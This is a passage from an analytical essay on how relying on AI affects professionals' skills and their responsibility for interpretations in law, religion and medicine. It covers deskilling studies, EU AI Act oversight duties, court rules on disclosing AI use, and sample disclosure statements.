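The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues, on reading comprehension. Participants answered five questions about short texts with or without GPT-5, then all answered three more without it. Those who had used AI got 76 per cent of the last three right and skipped 8 per cent, compared with 89 per cent and 1 per cent for the others. The session took about 13 minutes and participants had no reward for correct answers, so the result may reflect lost patience more than lost ability. The questions also came from practice material for a college entrance exam, in which each question has one right answer.

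Learning a source language resembles the programming experiment because a learner's errors have definite corrections. A student who asks AI to parse *ēgapēsen* in John 3:16 learns that it is an aorist, a past tense. A student who first guesses the present tense, and then asks why that is wrong, also learns which part of the word shows the tense. The second student will probably remember more, but somebody should test this in a Greek class.

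For sermons, the closest evidence comes from the essays in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. It suggests that a preacher who uses AI to explain the passage may end up knowing it better, while one who has AI write the sermon may give a good sermon but be unable to answer a question about it afterwards. The experiment cannot show how either use affects the preacher's spiritual formation, which is Elden's concern.

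Reading a case file requires noticing what matters and what is missing, and a reader who starts with a summary has had that done for them. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, later did without it. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from a good draft. The Minnesota trial doesn't settle whether using AI improves law students' later work without it, because the students could consult their AI-assisted memos during the next task.

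### Skills that people can give up

People have given up many skills without regret. Few lawyers can still find a precedent in printed digests as quickly as their predecessors did, and their clients are no worse off. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less. If a system does a task reliably and is always available, practising the task by hand may just be a waste of time.

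One way to tell which skills to keep is to ask who would notice if the system gave a wrong answer, and how. If a program miscalculates the interest on a late payment, a second program will catch the error, so nobody needs to be good at calculating interest by hand. If a summary of a trial record leaves out the one witness who contradicts the others, a second AI system might catch the omission, but it might also make the same mistake, so someone still needs the skill to check the summary against the record.

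A skill may also be worth keeping because another skill depends on it. A pastor who has never parsed Greek will struggle to judge whether *en* means "among" or "to" in Romans 16:7, so a seminary has a reason to teach parsing even if software can parse the verse reliably enough and graduates later leave parsing to it. The system's reliability doesn't matter where the work is meant to shape the person who does it, as in Elden's account of the sermon.

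The test does not require everyone to keep every skill. A court could rely on a few people who still read whole records, as long as they read enough to stay good at it and the others send them real cases.

### Practices for keeping skill

The most obvious way to keep the skill is to work on some cases without AI. Both the Polish and the Japanese doctors did this, but detection fell in Poland and did not fall in Japan, so it doesn't guarantee that the skill will last. None of the three colonoscopy studies varied the number of unaided cases, so they can't show how many are enough. An office that tries this should pick the cases at random, or people will choose easy ones to do unaided. It should also have a colleague review the results, because practice without correction can turn a mistake into a habit. Recording one's own reading before seeing the AI's gives some of the same practice on every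 case.

Withholding AI early in training has better support, especially from the mathematics trial, but the evidence is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees learned to stitch a wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed other trainees in sessions without the guidance. Unlike the mathematics students, who could copy the answer, these trainees had to make every stitch themselves.

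A seminary or law school might therefore withhold finished answers from beginners and let AI comment on their attempts. Fan describes a trial with 968 participants in which people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved considerably. The comments should be specific. In another trial Fan describes, students who got only prompts to reflect were less likely to revise their work than those who got direct advice.

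Unaided examinations show whether the other practices are working. Work done with AI is a poor measure of unaided skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI overstated what they could do alone afterwards. Fan also reports that after ChatGPT's release, scores on one learning platform fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. Supervision matters with adults too, because they may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings.

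Evidence that such examinations preserve skill, as well as measure it, is less direct. Fan cites research showing that people remember more when practice makes them recall and correct things themselves, as an examination does. For people who will supervise AI, the examination should include finding errors, because the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind on that task. An examiner could give a canon lawyer a decree, a fluent AI reading of it that overlooks an exception, and an hour to find the error using the code of canon law and no computer.

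## Assigning responsibility for an interpretation made with AI

A canon lawyer could pass such an examination and still have no chance to use the skill at work. If the office allows four minutes for each case and provides only the AI's summary, the lawyer signs rulings without being able to judge them. The signature is then nominal, because the person who formally decides lacks the time, information or standing to disagree.

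Standing is the easiest of these to overlook. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people may keep their formal authority while their institution makes it difficult or risky to use. If people can accept the AI's answer with a click but must write a page of justification to reject it, most will eventually accept it. They cite research on NarxCare, a US prescription-monitoring system. Physicians who prescribe outside its recommendations may become known as "overprescribers" and even risk their licences. They also cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk.

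Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias, because these people may follow a tool even when they clearly see its weaknesses. Training them to be more sceptical would therefore achieve little unless the institution also stopped penalising disagreement.

EU data protection law already treats some decisions as automated even though a person formally makes them. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on the score, even when a bank employee has the power to decide otherwise.

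### What real responsibility requires

Jovchevski and colleagues draw on military research for four conditions for responsibility: authority, expertise, awareness of the situation and enough time. An interpreter also needs reasons they can defend and access to the sources. An auditor can check each of these.

| The person needs | An auditor can check | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the person had each case open, compared with the length of the file | A policy promising "adequate time" |
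| Information | Whether the person could open the sources behind the AI's reading, and did | Access to the AI's summary |
| Expertise | Results of an unaided test that includes finding errors | A job title |
| Awareness | Whether the person can describe the kinds of case the system gets wrong | A warning on the screen |
| Authority | How much extra work a rejection takes, and what happened to people who rejected the AI's advice | A line in a job description |
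| Reasons | Whether the person can defend a few randomly chosen decisions without the AI | A signature |

Organisations often have only weak evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about oversight point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

The number of rejections also helps show how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors. In 200 cases, the reviewer should overrule it about five times, and the chance of never overruling it is less than 1 per cent. A reviewer with no rejections in 200 cases is therefore probably catching fewer than half of the errors, unless the system is more accurate than the office thinks.

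Nobody knows the error rate for disputed texts, so the auditor could instead add a few drafts with a misquoted source or a missing exception. The office must withdraw these drafts before they affect anyone.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It binds providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much. These requirements all apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

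The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the time stamps may no longer exist if an audit takes place after a year.

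Many people who interpret texts fall outside these rules. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists eight high-risk areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Religion is not among them, so the Act's oversight duties would not normally cover a tool that drafts sermons or fatwas. The justice category covers tools for judicial authorities and for alternative dispute resolution, so it would usually exclude a law firm's research tool but might include a tool for a religious tribunal that arbitrates disputes.

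Whether a court's AI system counts as high-risk depends on its task. On the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, systems that draft judgments or select precedents by analysing the facts of a case are high-risk, but those used for transcription or keyword searches are not. A system that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft has not addressed can also be exempt from the high-risk rules, which gives courts a reason to have judges write a draft before using AI. More questionably, the Commission treats a database that summarises published decisions as performing only "narrow procedural tasks", although a summary can leave out the minority reading.

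None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also softened organisations' training duty from ensuring that their staff understand AI well enough to taking measures to support that understanding. Providers who want to prepare can consult the *Human oversight guideline*, a guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

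### Why awareness may not be enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Warning people about automation bias might change their attitude, but it would not reduce the work of checking.

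The earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Flawed advice still misled physicians trained in AI, and teaching students in the simulated cockpit about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers some evidence that suitable people can resist bad advice. It compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9 per cent of the time. But the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice. The academy selects its students carefully, so their training may not explain the difference.

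### The legal criticism

Article 14 of the EU AI Act can leave overseers to resist automation bias that the system's design and their employer's decisions help to produce. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute some causes to the provider, which controls the interface and instructions, and others to the deployer, which controls workload, training and the working environment. Yet the Act explicitly assigns the duty to enable awareness of the bias only to the provider, and its article on deployers doesn't mention automation bias. A provider might consider the duty fulfilled after adding a paragraph about the bias to the manual, but an official with forty files to clear would have no more time to guard against it.

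Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, they think providers must take measures that reduce automation bias, and that deployers share this duty for the causes they control. The text partly supports this reading, since it requires providers to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The criticism therefore applies better to the awareness clause than to Article 14 as a whole. Courts have not yet settled what "effectively" requires.

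Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision does not show that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the instructions, the working conditions and the time stamps. A breach is even harder to prove for judicial rulings, since only another legal procedure can establish that a ruling was wrong. Providers may also avoid the duty by assessing their own systems as not high-risk, for example because they only support a human decision, although people can over-rely on those systems too.

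They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on every relevant bias, because providers who worry only about over-reliance may design systems that make people reject good advice. The best safeguard would be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, though they doubt that lawmakers would require anything so costly. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, goes further. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, he would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify and evaluate a system and win democratic approval before using it. This makes those who can change the workload responsible, but someone must still answer for each ruling.

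### What courts and religious bodies require

Lawyers' existing duty not to mislead the court covers fabricated citations whether or not they disclose using AI. Courts disagree about whether disclosure adds anything. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, compares several rules.

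| Court or judge | What lawyers must do |
|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | State on the first page of a brief that generative AI helped prepare it, and identify the parts if the judge asks |
| Magistrate Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Disclose the use of AI, the exact portions, the tool and how they used it, and certify every citation |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | State that AI did not generate the content of an affidavit or witness statement, and verify the citations in submissions prepared with AI |
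| Singapore | Ensure accuracy, and declare compliance with the guidance if the court asks |

The Council proposed no new rule for statements of case, the documents that set out each side's claims, as long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. It said AI is becoming so integrated into legal software that people may soon struggle to tell when they have used it, and it feared that disclosing AI use would lead to more questions and delay.

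Evidence is different, because a witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words and no citation check can show whether it is. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council's final report, in October 2026, recommended declarations of AI use for witness statements and expert reports. This needs a new practice direction, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, so it is not yet a general rule. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that one judge already told expert witnesses in November to be open about using AI.

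The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges in England and Wales personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. They must always read the underlying documents, but they generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. They should also discuss AI use with clerks and assistants, which addresses the failure in the two American courts whose staff had used AI without the judge's knowledge.

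Anyone can criticise the reasons in a judgment, which is the usual defence of this rule, but those reasons don't show whether the judge chose the reading or defended one that an AI had proposed. Disclosure can let other people test the AI's answer. Newsom's opinion included his questions to ChatGPT, so others could try different ones, and some got the opposite answer. Judges should probably disclose when an AI proposed or chose a disputed reading, even if they need not mention an ordinary search.

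Religious guidance covers who may decide in more detail than what to disclose. Leo XIV's advice to Rome's priests concerned writing homilies with AI, and al-Sharif's rules require muftis to review everything AI produces. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy includes documentation and transparency among its conditions, but in general terms. A congregation or fatwa office that wants a precise rule could adapt the Pennsylvania order by replacing legal citations with citations of scripture, hadith and commentaries.

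### Whether deference wrongs people

Jovchevski and colleagues are more concerned with a radiologist who looks at the contrary evidence and still defers to the AI than with one who negligently never looks. In their example, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices the nodule's irregular, spiky edges and the patient's history of smoking, both recognised warning signs, but trusts the system and discharges the patient without follow-up.

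Jovchevski and colleagues draw on the debate over autonomous weapons. They argue that decisions that gravely affect people should show concern for them as human beings, which a machine cannot do. Keeping a person involved meets this demand only if that person exercises judgement and can justify the decision with reasons that apply to the case. The radiologist who defers can say only that the system has usually been right, so the patient does not get the judgement that the radiologist was there to provide. Jovchevski and colleagues even consider an error made through such deference more troubling than the same error by an autonomous system that someone had openly authorised to decide.

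They make this argument about people who follow advice despite evidence against it, but their reasoning seems to apply even when the advice is right. If the nodule proves harmless, the radiologist's justification is no better. The patient has the same kind of complaint as a litigant whose judge reached the correct result without reading the file. They do accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task that people cannot check.

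A patient harmed by a worse human decision has a stronger complaint. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the system misjudges 40 nodules, while radiologists who insist on their own judgement misjudge 70. The 30 additional patients would take little comfort from knowing that a person had judged their scans. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise warn that overseers who correct a system too often may violate the rights of the people affected.

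In diagnosis this reply is convincing, with one qualification. The system's record is a reason that concerns the patient, because it bears on how likely she is to have cancer. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that a record alone is not enough, since the person is there to keep the system's advice open to challenge. But that assumes a person should be there, which the reply disputes. The qualification is that the system's average performance over 1,000 nodules may be a poor guide to its performance on nodules with spiky edges in smokers. A radiologist who knows only the system's general record has no good reason to set aside those warning signs.

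The duty to judge is also stronger when an institution has promised human judgement. A hospital that trusts its system more than its radiologists for some nodules should say so, and should name someone who answers for that policy. A radiologist's signature on decisions the radiologist does not make misleads the patient, however accurate the system is.

For a disputed text, the reply is much weaker because people cannot agree which decision was worse. The party who loses an argument over the meaning of "landscaping" has no equivalent of a biopsy to prove the decision wrong, but can demand that the judge who had authority to decide explain the decision, including why the other reading failed. Telling that party that the system is usually right is not such an explanation. This applies only to the interpretive part of the case. Someone who loses because a judge miscounted the days to a deadline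 would have been better off with a reliable program.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to help people keep judging for themselves. Reflection machines show the user questions, such as what other interpretation is possible. "Defeaters" present evidence against the system's advice, such as laboratory results that fit a different diagnosis. A legal version could show the precedent that least fits the proposed reading. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to answer the questions mechanically or ignore the contrary evidence, especially if there is too much of it.

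### What a useful disclosure contains

"AI assisted in the preparation of this document" could refer to a spelling check or to an interpretation that the author never examined. A useful disclosure tells readers what they may need to check. It names the tool and its version, describes what the AI did and identifies the passages affected. It also states whether the author had formed an interpretation before using the tool, what they verified, what they left unchecked and who will answer questions. It can omit spelling, formatting and transcription, as the Civil Justice Council proposed for its own declarations.

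A disclosure for a legal opinion on an insurance clause might read:

> I wrote my own reading of "landscaping" (paragraphs 4 to 9) before using AI. I then asked Model X, version 2, for cases on the term and for the insurer's best argument. The model drafted paragraph 12, which I revised. I read all seven cited cases in full in an official database. I did not research the law of other states. I am responsible for this opinion and can explain every part of it.

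A pastor who followed the procedure for Romans 16:7 might add this to a commentary:

> I read the verse in Greek and preferred "outstanding among the apostles". I then asked Model X, version 2, for the strongest case for "well known to the apostles". It led me to a line of Euripides and an article by Burer and Wallace, and I read both. They made me less certain, but I kept my reading. I did not check every example in the article. The model wrote none of this commentary. Please send corrections to me.

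The admissions about unchecked material are probably the most useful sentences in a disclosure, because they show a colleague where to start checking. Authors will also be most tempted to leave these sentences out. If a court or church treats every admission as a fault, its members will soon learn to write disclosures without any admissions.

A disclosure can also be false. The lawyer may not have read the seven cases, or may misremember reading them, as some pilots remembered signs of a fire that were never there. A reviewer can check the disclosure against dated notes of the first reading and a record of the sources opened. The author can keep these records privately, since a lawyer's questions to an AI may reveal a client's confidences and a pastor's may reveal a parishioner's.
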